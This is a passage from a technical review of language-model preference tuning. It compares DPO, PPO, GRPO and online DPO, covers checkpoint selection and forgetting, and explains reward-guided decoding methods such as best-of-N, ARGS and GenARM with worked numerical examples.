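| PKU-SafeRLHF | harmless, then helpful | 95.6% | 95.9% |
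| PKU-SafeRLHF | helpful, then harmless | 67.3% | 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback | instruction-following, then honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | honesty, then instruction-following | 82.4% | 84.1% |

Accuracy on the earlier preference fell in five of the eight cases, but never below 50%. The preference persisted when its training signal was very strong, as with harmlessness in PKU-SafeRLHF, or when the two objectives overlapped. In UltraFeedback, training on instruction-following alone had already raised accuracy on honesty to 84.3%, so the second stage mostly continued the same training.

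During harmlessness training on PKU-SafeRLHF, the mean helpfulness margin doubled while accuracy fell by about ten points, so large gains on some pairs outweighed losses on others in the average. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on HH-RLHF, the largest losses were on the pairs that the model had ranked most confidently.

The gradients of the two objectives were nearly perpendicular in every case, which Bhandari and colleagues take as evidence that the objectives don't directly conflict. That evidence is weak, because with 84 million trainable parameters, unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. A simpler contributor to the forgetting may be that they reset the reference model at the start of each stage, as is common. $\beta$ therefore limits drift only from the previous stage's model, and nothing holds the policy near the original model.

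The study covers one model and scores fixed responses, so it doesn't show how the model's own answers changed. Mixing old preference data into the new stage is a sensible precaution. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) made half its training data general preference pairs, and its DPO stage lowered the average of six benchmarks by only 0.8 points. The experiment didn't measure how much of that stability came from the mixing.

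### When to stop

Developers should choose which checkpoint to keep by judging samples from each one and comparing held-out win rates. The best checkpoint can come within the first tenth of an epoch, so they should save checkpoints more often early on. Reading some of the samples also helps to catch problems such as repetition. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, the share of responses that repeated themselves up to the length limit rose from 2.8% at the best checkpoint to 14% at the last.

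The winning checkpoint then needs a second test on new prompts, because the highest of several noisy scores is probably an overestimate. With 500 prompts and a true win rate near 50%, the best of ten equally good checkpoints would score about 3 percentage points too high on average if their errors were independent.

A sweep over $\beta$ should compare the best checkpoint from each run. Comparing only the final checkpoints penalises small values of $\beta$, because those runs tend to peak early and then decline. Reasonable starting values for the standard loss are 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3. Plotting win rate against KL divergence for all saved checkpoints shows whether a run has passed its peak, and plotting it against average answer length shows whether the gains come mostly from longer answers.

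The developer should set the largest acceptable drop for each important ability, then re-test them all before replacing the old model. The tests should cover mathematics, code, refusals and any preference from an earlier stage, using both generated answers and fixed pairs. If a score falls too far, the developer can start with the easiest options, an earlier checkpoint or a higher $\beta$, and then try another run with some of the old data mixed in.

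## Choosing between DPO and reinforcement learning

DPO takes much less compute than PPO, so it would be the better choice if the two produced equally good models. The first experiments with DPO suggested that they did, but most later comparisons favour reinforcement learning. The size of its lead varies widely. On general benchmarks it can be under one point, while in one programming contest test the PPO model solved 22% of the problems and the DPO model solved none.

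### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the simplest task, a GPT-2 model had to write a positive continuation of the opening of a film review. A sentiment classifier labelled the training pairs and also served as the true reward, so the researchers could measure exactly how well each method did. They made 22 training runs with DPO, PPO and simpler baselines. For most methods, they varied how far the trained model could drift from the reference model. Every 100 steps, they recorded the average reward and the KL divergence from the reference model. DPO earned the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, even compared with versions of PPO that received the classifier's true score.

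A poor reward model can't explain that last result, because those versions of PPO didn't use a learned one. Both methods have the same objective, so PPO must have optimised it less well than DPO.

The second task was summarising Reddit posts with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. At temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely token, GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's. At high temperatures, which make sampling more random, PPO's performance could fall to the level of the base model, while DPO's dropped much less. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the human-written summaries and PPO won 26%.

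The researchers then checked GPT-4's judgments against human judgments. Each row below gives the share of comparisons that a model won against PPO at temperature 0. In the "concise" prompt, the researchers asked GPT-4 to consider brevity as well as content.

| Model | GPT-4, simple prompt | GPT-4, concise prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 47% | 54% | 58% |
| SFT, temperature 0.25 | 27% | 32% | 43% |
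| PPO, temperature 1 | 13% | 12% | 17% |

On the DPO comparisons, people agreed with GPT-4 67–70% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another (65%). But which method won depended on GPT-4's prompt. PPO won with the simple prompt and DPO with the concise one, which the researchers used for their main results because it matched human judgments better. The human preference rate for DPO comes from 272 responses, so its standard error is about 3 points, and DPO's lead is probably real but modest.

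The dialogue experiment is the weakest evidence about PPO. A 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with DPO on HH-RLHF matched or beat best-of-128 sampling. For PPO, the researchers used a publicly available model and found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the untuned Pythia model. They treated best-of-128 as a rough substitute for PPO. However, best-of-128 only selects among responses the starting model already writes. Its KL divergence from that model can't exceed about 3.9, and a well-trained PPO model can move much further.

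### PPO with better tuning

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, suspected that weak implementations had held PPO back. They tested three changes: normalising the advantages within each batch, using much larger batches, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy. After SFT, a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, within five attempts. Basic PPO lowered this to 18.0%. Adding the three changes one after another raised it to 38.1%, 42.3% and 44.4%.

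The next table compares the tuned PPO with DPO. In iterative DPO, the model generates new responses, and a reward model or a set of program tests labels them. The first three rows use Llama 2 7B and the last two use Code Llama 34B. For CodeContests, a set of harder competition problems, the model writes 1,000 programs per problem and submits ten.

| Test | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
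| HH-RLHF, score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| SafeRLHF, safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| SafeRLHF, helpfulness relative to a public model | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, introductory problems solved | 38.6% | not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests, problems solved | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

PPO had a moderate advantage over DPO in dialogue. With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO's responses won 42% of comparisons on HH-RLHF and DPO's won 30%, with the rest tied. On SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness, DPO made the model safe but less helpful, while PPO improved both.

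DPO's zero on CodeContests needs more caution. Xu and colleagues report that the DPO model wrote many meaningless snippets after one epoch. It had solved 15.2% of the problems before training and solved none afterwards, so it had broken down, as in the cases of displacement and collapse described earlier. A gentler training run might have avoided this. The result shows that DPO can fail badly on code, but not how well it can do. The training signals also differed. PPO learned from its own programs, scored by the tests, while DPO learned from correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset.

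DPO also depended more on its starting point. When both methods started from a general SFT model that had not been trained on the SafeRLHF data, PPO reached a safety rate of 99.5% and DPO reached 55.4%. Fine-tuning the model on safe responses before DPO raised DPO's rate to 71.8%. Also removing pairs whose responses had the same safety label raised it to 95.8%, but discarding the pairs with two safe responses made the model less helpful.

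### The same labels for both methods

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* better shows what a developer can expect on general tasks. The researchers started from Tülu 2 13B and used five preference datasets, most of them cut to 60,908 pairs. DPO trained on the pairs directly. For PPO, they trained a reward model on the same pairs and then ran PPO on the same prompts, so neither method had extra labels.

PPO had a higher average score than DPO on all five datasets, with a mean lead of 0.7 points. Its largest leads were in coding (2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), but it trailed DPO by 2.5 points in truthfulness. The PPO models were far more likely to work through a reasoning problem step by step before answering, which may explain part of the gain.

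The choice of data mattered much more than the choice of method. Across 14 datasets, the average score after DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Switching from DPO to PPO on the best dataset, UltraFeedback, raised the average to 62.2. Using a much larger reward model, with 70 billion parameters, raised it only to 62.8, although that model had done far better in best-of-16 tests. Most of that extra gain came from school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%.

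PPO also remained easier to get wrong. In a repeat with Llama 3 8B, DPO averaged 64.1 and PPO with the large reward model averaged 65.8. Adding more mathematics and coding prompts to the PPO run lowered its average to 58.9, below the SFT model's 61.3.

### Stale responses

PPO and DPO differ in their loss, their models and their data, so these comparisons can't show which difference matters. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of the data by using the IPO loss for both online and offline training. Offline training used a fixed set of pairs. Online training sampled new pairs from the current policy and labelled them with a preference model trained on the same fixed pairs. An 11-billion-parameter model replaced the human labellers, and most of the policies had 770 million parameters.

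Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets and usually did better at the same KL divergence. The researchers tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training, which makes the result more convincing. However, they didn't use equal computation for both, and the models were small even for 2024.

They then tested possible explanations:

- Online training sees a wider variety of responses. The researchers saved all the pairs from an online run, shuffled them and used them for offline training. This barely helped on most of the datasets, although the policy saw exactly the same text. Light shuffling did no harm, but heavy shuffling did.
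- The fixed responses are too poor. Replacing them with pairs from the finished online policy, which were much better, left the offline policy's win rate low.
- Offline policies are worse at telling good responses from bad. In fact, they ranked 60–70% of the fixed pairs correctly, while online policies ranked about half correctly and still wrote better responses.
- The policies are too small. The gap narrowed with models of up to 11 billion parameters, but slowly.

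The shuffling experiment suggests that timing matters. As training changes the policy, the fixed pairs become less relevant because they contain responses it would no longer generate. Offline training did better when at least one response in each pair came from the SFT model, which keeps the data relevant at the start. This fits the Tülu 3 finding that on-policy responses help DPO.

### Poor coverage

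Song and colleagues give a theoretical reason why fixed data can fail. They measure coverage by the largest ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over all prompts and responses, assuming that the reference model wrote the training responses. DPO's guarantee requires a limit $C$ on this ratio for every possible policy. One possible policy gives the same response $y$ with probability 1, so $C$ must be at least $1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$. For a response with a log-probability of −45, this minimum is about $3 \times 10^{19}$, and most strings are far less likely than that response. The error bound for DPO grows in proportion to $C$, so it guarantees almost nothing for a language model.

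Reinforcement learning needs the limit only for policies near the reference model. Suppose the reward model's scores always lie between $-R$ and $R$. The policy that maximises the RLHF objective must do at least as well as the reference model, which pays no KL penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r] \quad\Rightarrow\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \frac{2R}{\beta}$$

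With $R = 5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the divergence can't exceed 100. This limit is loose, but DPO has none because its implicit reward has no fixed range.

If a lack of control over drift causes the gap, adding that control should close it. Song and colleagues tested this with HyPO, which keeps the DPO loss on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabeled samples from the policy. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%. Its win rate was still below PPO's on the same task, so drift explains only part of the gap.

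These results are consistent with the shuffling experiment. Shuffled online data contain a wide range of responses, but a policy trained offline on them can still drift to text outside that range, and nothing then corrects it. Online training samples from the current policy, so it can correct such mistakes soon after they appear.

### Is judging easier than generating?

It is not obvious why online training would outperform DPO when its reward model learns from the same labels. Sampling from the policy produces no new human judgments, and passing the labels through a reward model can only lose information. Swamy and colleagues looked for an explanation consistent with both points.

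One study used the DPO loss to train Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, both offline and online. For online training, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new preference pair. With the same starting model, settings and number of training steps, the online version won 10–12 percentage points more of its comparisons. The lead stayed about the same when the researchers trained on smaller fractions of the preference data. A round of online training also improved a model that had already finished offline DPO, without new human labels.

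Swamy and colleagues propose that recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one. If so, a reward model can learn the simpler task from limited data, and reinforcement learning then searches only for policies that the reward model scores highly. DPO has to find a good policy directly, among many more candidates. As evidence, they found that reward models much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as reward models the same size as the policy.

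If the hypothesis is right, the gap should vanish when judging is as hard as generating. Two experiments tested this. In the first, summaries were only two words long, and online training gained about one percentage point. The second replaced human preference with ROUGE-L, a score for word overlap with a particular human-written summary. A model has to know the human summary to judge by that score, and a model that knows it could copy it. Online training gave no improvement in this case.

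The results of both tests have other possible explanations. Two-word summaries leave few possible responses, so fixed data cover them much better. A reward model can't predict overlap with a summary it has never seen, so the ROUGE-L result may only reflect an inaccurate reward model. The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment by Razin and colleagues also fits the hypothesis poorly, because a DPO model learned to judge routes almost perfectly without learning to generate any. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this hypothesis than against its rivals.

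Under all three explanations, training on the policy's new responses is likely to help if a reward model can judge them reliably.

### Online DPO

Developers can train on fresh responses without switching to PPO. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes a version of DPO in which the current policy writes two responses to each prompt, another language model picks the better one, and the policy takes a DPO step on the pair. A reward model can pick the better response instead. The loss is unchanged, and there is still no value model. But the policy has to generate responses during training, so the reference log-probabilities can no longer be computed in advance.

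*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measurement of how much this helps. It compares DPO with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a relative of PPO that became popular for training reasoning models. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and uses each one's reward minus the group average as its advantage, which removes the need for a value model. If one of four responses is correct and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the correct response has an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others has −0.25.

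All runs started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The starting model generated all the responses in the offline runs, while the current policy generated them at every step in the online runs. Semi-online runs updated the generating model only every few steps. For mathematics, a program checked the answers, and each DPO pair contained a correct and an incorrect solution. For general requests, a reward model scored the responses, and the best and worst formed the pair. The last two columns below give scores with GPT-4o as the judge.

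| Training | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 21.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 38.3% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 59.4% | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 60.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 55.0% | 54.3 |

Online DPO closed the whole gap between offline DPO and GRPO on Math500 and AlpacaEval 2. On Arena-Hard it closed about three quarters of the gap, or all of it when an older GPT-4 model was the judge. The offline pairs came from the starting model and were labelled by the same checker or reward model, so offline DPO most likely did worse because its responses were not regenerated as the model changed during training.

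The responses can come from a slightly older copy of the model. On Math500, updating the generating model only every 100 steps gave 58.9%, which matches fully online training within the margin of error. A developer can therefore generate a large batch of responses, train on it for a while and repeat, which is simpler than generating new responses at every training step.

These results look much better than those of Xu and colleagues, whose iterative DPO closed about 60% of the gap to PPO on the HH-RLHF reward score and made the code models worse. The code models may have become worse because of how Xu and colleagues handled prompts for which none of five sampled programs was correct. They used a solution from the dataset as the preferred response, so many pairs contained one program from the model and one from another source. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped such prompts. The tasks and models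 also differed, so it is uncertain whether online DPO matches reinforcement learning on hard programming problems.

### DPO in published training recipes

DPO took a few months to catch on, which Lambert attributes to the search for suitable data and settings, especially the surprisingly low learning rates. Zephyr-β then popularised it in October 2023, and Llama 3 Instruct showed in 2024 that it worked for very large models. Meta trained Llama 3 in several rounds and drew most of each round's preference data from recent models, so its method was closer to iterative DPO than to a single pass over an old dataset.

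Tülu 3, released in November 2024, was trained with SFT, then DPO, and then reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check. DPO improved general response quality, which no program can score, and reinforcement learning improved mathematics and precise instruction-following. Olmo 3 kept this order a year later, and its DPO stage used the delta-learning pairs described earlier.

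Reinforcement learning became the main way to train reasoning ability. Swamy and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 both learned to reason through on-policy reinforcement learning. Some 2026 recipes go further and use reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models, for example one for mathematics and one for code, then distil them into a single model by training it on their outputs. The specialists then supply much of the guidance that preference pairs would otherwise provide.

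DPO still appears in new work, however. Olmo 3 and the *Thomson* recipe of 2026 both use it as a preparatory stage before reinforcement learning, though these two examples don't show that most current models use it. The companies behind the strongest closed models publish too little about their training for anyone to tell whether they still use DPO.

### Which method suits which project

Offline DPO is a sensible starting point for developers who want a better general assistant and have good preference pairs but no reliable way to score new responses. Lambert likewise recommends that most practitioners start with DPO on synthetic preferences. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* found that PPO led DPO by 0.7 points on average, so at this stage improving the data will probably help more than switching to PPO. Offline DPO also suits groups that lack the compute to generate text throughout training or need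 to repeat many small experiments.

A developer who has a good reward model or judge should consider online or semi-online DPO next. To test it with little compute, the developer can have the finished DPO model write several responses to each of a few thousand prompts, label the best and worst, and train for one more round. If the win rate on held-out prompts rises, stale data were limiting the model, and further rounds are worth trying. If it doesn't, the judge may be too weak, or the model may already be close to the best it can reach with that judge. Online training can still over-optimise, so the developer needs a different judge for evaluation.

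The case for reinforcement learning is strongest when a program can check the result, as in mathematics and code. The reward is hard to exploit, the program can label new responses automatically, and the policy can keep improving beyond the quality of any existing dataset. Reinforcement learning also makes sense for tasks with many steps, since Swamy and colleagues expect the advantage of online training to grow with the amount of planning, although they didn't test this. GRPO is usually easier to try than PPO because it has no value model. Neither GRPO nor online DPO learns anything from a prompt if every sampled answer is wrong, so the starting model must already solve some of the problems.

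The developer should also allow time for tuning before choosing reinforcement learning. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, basic PPO more than halved the model's success rate on introductory APPS problems, and PPO raised the rate above its starting level only with both normalised advantages and larger batches. A team that can make only one or two attempts is more likely to get a usable model from DPO.

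## Guiding a frozen model with rewards while it generates

DPO and reinforcement learning both use preferences to change the model's weights. Reward-guided decoding leaves the weights fixed and uses a reward to choose among tokens, segments or whole responses during generation. Its target is the distribution from which the DPO derivation starts, where each response's probability is proportional to its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. The reference model here is the frozen model, usually called the base model.

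A decoding method has to sample from this target directly. The difficulty is that the reward belongs to a finished response, while the model must choose its next token now. Adding up the target probabilities of all responses that begin with the same tokens gives the exact rule for the next one:

$$\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\Big|\;x,\,y_{\le t}\Big]$$

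The expectation averages over the base model's possible completions after token $y_t$. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the base model gives two tokens equal probability. After the first token, half of the completions have a reward of 2 and half have a reward of 0. After the second token, every completion has a reward of 1. The averages of $e^{r}$ are 4.19 and 2.72, so the first token should have a probability of 0.61. Computing such an average exactly would require scoring every possible completion. Practical methods differ mainly in how they estimate the average or avoid computing it.

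### What guidance can and can't fix

With guidance, the developer sets $\beta$ during generation, so trying another value only takes a different setting in the decoding program. DPO requires a new training run for each value. The developer can also combine rewards for several preferences and change their weights for each user, whereas training on one preference after another with DPO can weaken the earlier one. A small reward model can guide a much larger language model, so the developer doesn't have to fine-tune the large one. Because the language model's weights never change, switching the guide off restores the original model exactly.

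Guiding generation with a reward model doesn't correct errors in the reward. Reward models learn from the same kind of preference pairs as DPO, so wrong labels, length bias and cyclic preferences affect them too, and stronger guidance makes the output follow their errors more closely. Guidance also adds computation to every response, and it can require access that users don't have. Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* that methods that intervene during decoding often need the model's internals, which providers of closed models don't expose. Best-of-N avoids this problem because it needs only the finished text.

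### Scoring whole responses

Best-of-N avoids estimating the value of unfinished text by waiting until N responses are complete. The example from the derivation of DPO, with three possible responses, shows how close this comes to the target:

| | A (reward 1) | B (reward 2) | C (reward 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Target distribution, $\beta = 1$ | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
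| Best of 2 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| Best of 3 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| Best of 16 | 0.003 | 0.997 | 0.000 |

Raising N has much the same effect as lowering $\beta$, but in this example the two distributions never match exactly. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the responses, so it would give the same probabilities if B's reward were 200. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that best-of-N asymptotically optimises the KL-penalised objective.

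The AISP paper points out that best-of-N draws its samples independently, so a good response does nothing to improve the next one. AISP instead adds random noise to the output of the model's penultimate layer at each position and scores the resulting responses with a reward model. It then moves the centre of the noise towards the perturbations that earned high rewards and samples again. AISP reached higher rewards than best-of-N with the same number of samples. Whether the responses were better depends on the reward model, because a more efficient search also needs fewer samples to find responses that the reward model overrates.

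TreeBoN reduces the cost in another way. It scores partial responses, drops the weak ones early and continues several times from the strong ones.

### Scoring segments, fragments and short completions

In CARDS, the model writes a response in short, meaningful segments. After each one, an ordinary reward model scores the response so far, and the program either keeps the segment or samples another. Rejecting a bad continuation therefore discards only that segment, not the whole response.

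*Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* compares these methods on prompts from HH-RLHF. With Llama 3 8B as the base model, best-of-10 called the model 1,280 times per response, TreeBoN 841 times and CARDS 791 times. The three methods' average scores from a larger "gold" reward model were nearly equal, between 6.37 and 6.44, against 5.63 for the unguided model. With OPT-6.7B and a reward model of only 125 million parameters, CARDS scored 2.93, below the unguided model's 3.21. Each figure comes from a single run, but the second comparison shows that guidance from a weak reward model can make responses worse.

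ARGS makes a decision at every token. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, take the base model's $k$ most likely next tokens, attach each one to the text so far and score the result with an ordinary reward model. The score of a candidate token $v$ is

$$s(v) = \mathrm{LM}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + w\, r\big([x, y_{<t}, v]\big)$$

where $\mathrm{LM}$ is the base model's own score for the token and $w$ sets the strength of the guidance, like $1/\beta$ in the target distribution. ARGS either picks the token with the highest score or samples from a softmax over the $k$ scores. Each token requires one step of the base model and $k$ steps of the reward model. Using 40 candidates made little difference compared with 10.

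On HH-RLHF, ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most likely token. This isn't strong evidence of better responses, because the same reward model guided the generation and scored the results. GPT-4, a somewhat more independent judge, rated ARGS's response as better or equal on 64.33% of prompts. As the reward weight $w$ increased, the average reward rose and then fell, even though the same reward model was used for guidance and scoring. Picking the fragment with the highest reward at each step therefore doesn't reliably produce the full response with the highest reward.

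An ordinary reward model is trained only on complete responses. Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe together, and the reply so far is "Yes, most people can take". It might continue with a clear warning about kidney disease or end without one. The exact rule averages over these possible endings, while the reward model scores the fragment as a complete answer that stops mid-sentence. Because the candidates differ by a single token, a small scoring error can determine which one is chosen, and every later choice then builds on that token.

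These errors can build up more in long responses. When Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) tried ARGS on general requests in *GenARM*, they got gibberish with $w = 1.5$, the value Khanov and colleagues had used for replies of at most 128 tokens. The largest value that avoided gibberish was 0.4.

For each of ten candidate tokens, Transfer-Q uses the model to generate a continuation, scores the result with the reward model, and uses these scores to select the token. This is closer to the exact rule, though a single continuation gives only a noisy estimate of the average over all possible continuations. To save time, the implementation stops each continuation after 20 tokens, so the reward model often still scores unfinished text. Even with this limit, a 128-token response can require generating 25,600 tokens of continuations.

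### Scoring next tokens with GenARM

GenARM replaces the ordinary reward model with a second language model, $\pi_r$, which serves as the guide. The reward of a response is its log-probability under the guide, so it splits into one term per token:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_t \log\pi_r(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The guide trains on ordinary preference pairs, with the loss

$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta_r\log\pi_r(y_w\mid x) - \beta_r\log\pi_r(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

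This is DPO's loss without the reference terms. The coefficient $\beta_r$ is used in training and is separate from the $\beta$ that sets the strength of the guidance during generation. A guide that Xu and colleagues trained for harmlessness gave high token rewards to words like "respect" and "kind" and low ones to "ignore" and "cruel", although the labels applied only to whole responses. Training took about 4% longer than for an ordinary reward model of the same size.

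Without a reference model, the guide isn't tied to a particular base model and can guide any model with the same vocabulary, including a much larger one. Removing the reference terms also changes how length affects training. Suppose the preferred response has 300 tokens, the dispreferred one has 200, and the guide starts with an average log-probability of −1 per token for both. With $\beta_r = 0.05$, the expression inside $\sigma$ is $-15 + 10 = -5$, so the loss starts at 5.01 instead of 0.693 and the gradient weight at 0.99 instead of 0.5. If the lengths were swapped, the weight would start at 0.01. Pairs with a longer preferred response therefore dominate early training, the reverse of R-DPO's length correction. A developer should check whether the guide has learned to favour long answers.

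During generation, the guide's probabilities multiply the base model's:

$$\tilde\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\pi_r(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose the base model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the guide gives them 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. At full strength ($\beta = 1$), multiplying each token's two probabilities gives 0.06, 0.18 and 0.03. Dividing by their sum, 0.27, gives the new probabilities 0.22, 0.67 and 0.11.

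| Token | Base | Guide | Half strength ($\beta = 2$) | Full strength ($\beta = 1$) | Double strength ($\beta = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

"Full strength" is stronger than it may sound. The labels determine the scale of $\beta_r\log\pi_r$, but the decoding rule uses $\log\pi_r$ without the coefficient. On the labels' scale, the KL penalty therefore has weight $\beta\beta_r$, which is only 0.05 when $\beta_r = 0.05$ and $\beta = 1$.

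Each token takes one pass of the base model and one of the guide. Xu and colleagues prove that a guide of this form can express any reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, so the right guide could lead the base model to any target distribution. That proof applies to whole responses. The decoding rule avoids look-ahead by rescaling the probabilities separately at every token, which is an approximation.

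A two-word response shows the difference. Suppose the base model and the guide both give opening words A and B equal probability. After A, the base model gives two possible continuations probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the guide gives them the reverse. After B, both models give the same continuation 0.9 and the other 0.1. Multiplying the probabilities of complete responses and rescaling once gives A a probability of 0.18, because the two models favor different continuations after it. GenARM's rule gives A a probability of 0.5, because the models' probabilities differ only at the next token.

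Xu and colleagues also interpret the guide's token rewards as advantages that already include each token's effect on later rewards. But this interpretation assumes a preference model other than Bradley–Terry. It also leaves out the base model, and in this example the problem is how the base model would continue.

### Following several preferences at once

GenARM can use a separate guide for each preference. It multiplies the base model's probability for a token by each guide's probability raised to the power $\alpha_i/\beta$, where $\alpha_i$ is the weight of preference $i$. In the example above, suppose a second guide gives the three tokens 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. With weights of 0.5 each and $\beta = 1$, the final probabilities are 0.55, 0.30 and 0.14. These are close to the base model's probabilities because the two guides give very different probabilities to the first two tokens, and their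 effects nearly cancel.

In one example from Xu and colleagues, a compromise between helpfulness and harmlessness worked well. Asked how to post a tweet that appears to come from the president, a DPO model trained for helpfulness explained how to do it, and one trained for harmlessness only discouraged it. GenARM, with the two preferences weighted equally, warned of the legal risk and suggested quoting official tweets or using a parody account.

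Separate guides have two drawbacks, which Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, set out to remove. Every additional preference requires another model at each token, and guides that trained separately may conflict when the developer combines them. PARM trains one guide that takes the preference weights as an input. It adapts each weight matrix $\theta_0$ with a variant of LoRA:

$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_0 + s\,B\,W(\alpha)\,A$$

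As in LoRA, $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices and $s$ is a fixed scale. The small matrix $W(\alpha)$ between them has one part that all preferences share and another that depends on the weights in $\alpha$, so changing those weights changes only a few numbers.

Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) argue in *UniARM* that PARM can still mix up the features of different preferences. Their guide extracts one shared set of features, then scales and shifts them according to the requested weights. UniARM improved hypervolume by 18.5% on a safety task. Hypervolume measures the quality and range of the trade-offs a method can reach. These designs help with conflicts between guides, but a developer still has to choose the weights.

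### Using DPO's own log-ratio

A developer who has already run DPO has a token-level reward without further training. The log-ratio between the DPO model and its SFT checkpoint is a sum over tokens, so each term can score a candidate next token. Several decoding methods use this reward.

The log-ratio between a DPO model and its reference model can be used to change $\beta$ after training. If the DPO model is optimal for $\beta$, multiplying the log-ratio by $\lambda$ and adding it to the reference model's log-probability gives the target distribution for $\beta/\lambda$. Decoding-time realignment approximates this at each token, so one DPO run can replace a sweep over $\beta$. Emulated fine-tuning adds the log-ratio from a small DPO model to the scores of a larger frozen model.

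Reward-shifted speculative sampling makes the second idea faster. In ordinary speculative sampling, a small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them in a single pass. Each token is accepted with a probability that depends on the ratio between the two models' probabilities for it. Training the draft model with DPO makes the models disagree more often, which lowered the acceptance rate from 33% to 8% when OPT-125M drafted for OPT-6.7B. The shifted version instead compares the large model with the draft model's SFT checkpoint, so it no longer rejects tokens just because DPO made them more likely. In the comparison with CARDS on Llama 3 8B, it needed 86 calls to the large model per response, compared with 791 for CARDS, but scored 6.14 to CARDS's 6.41. The proof that its output follows the target distribution assumes that the draft model has learned the reward perfectly,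 which is hard to check because the true reward is unknown.

Alignment-Aware Decoding goes further and drops the target distribution. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, start from the fact that even a perfect DPO model can favour a worse response if the reference model favoured it strongly enough. To remove this inherited preference, they choose the token with the highest log-ratio:

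$$y_t = \arg\max_{v \in V_\alpha}\ \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The set $V_\alpha$ contains the tokens whose probability under the DPO model is at least $\alpha$ times that of its most likely token. Suppose the SFT model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.001, and the DPO model gives them 0.60, 0.35 and 0.004. Greedy decoding with the DPO model picks the first. The ratios of DPO to SFT probability are 0.86, 1.4 and 4, so the log-ratio alone would pick the third, even though both models give it a very low probability. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the cutoff is 0.06, so the third token is excluded and the method picks the second.

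This filter serves the same purpose as the KL penalty. Without it, the method usually produces degenerate text, because a tiny change in a rare token's probability can make its ratio huge. Performance peaked with $\alpha$ between about 0.1 and 0.2.

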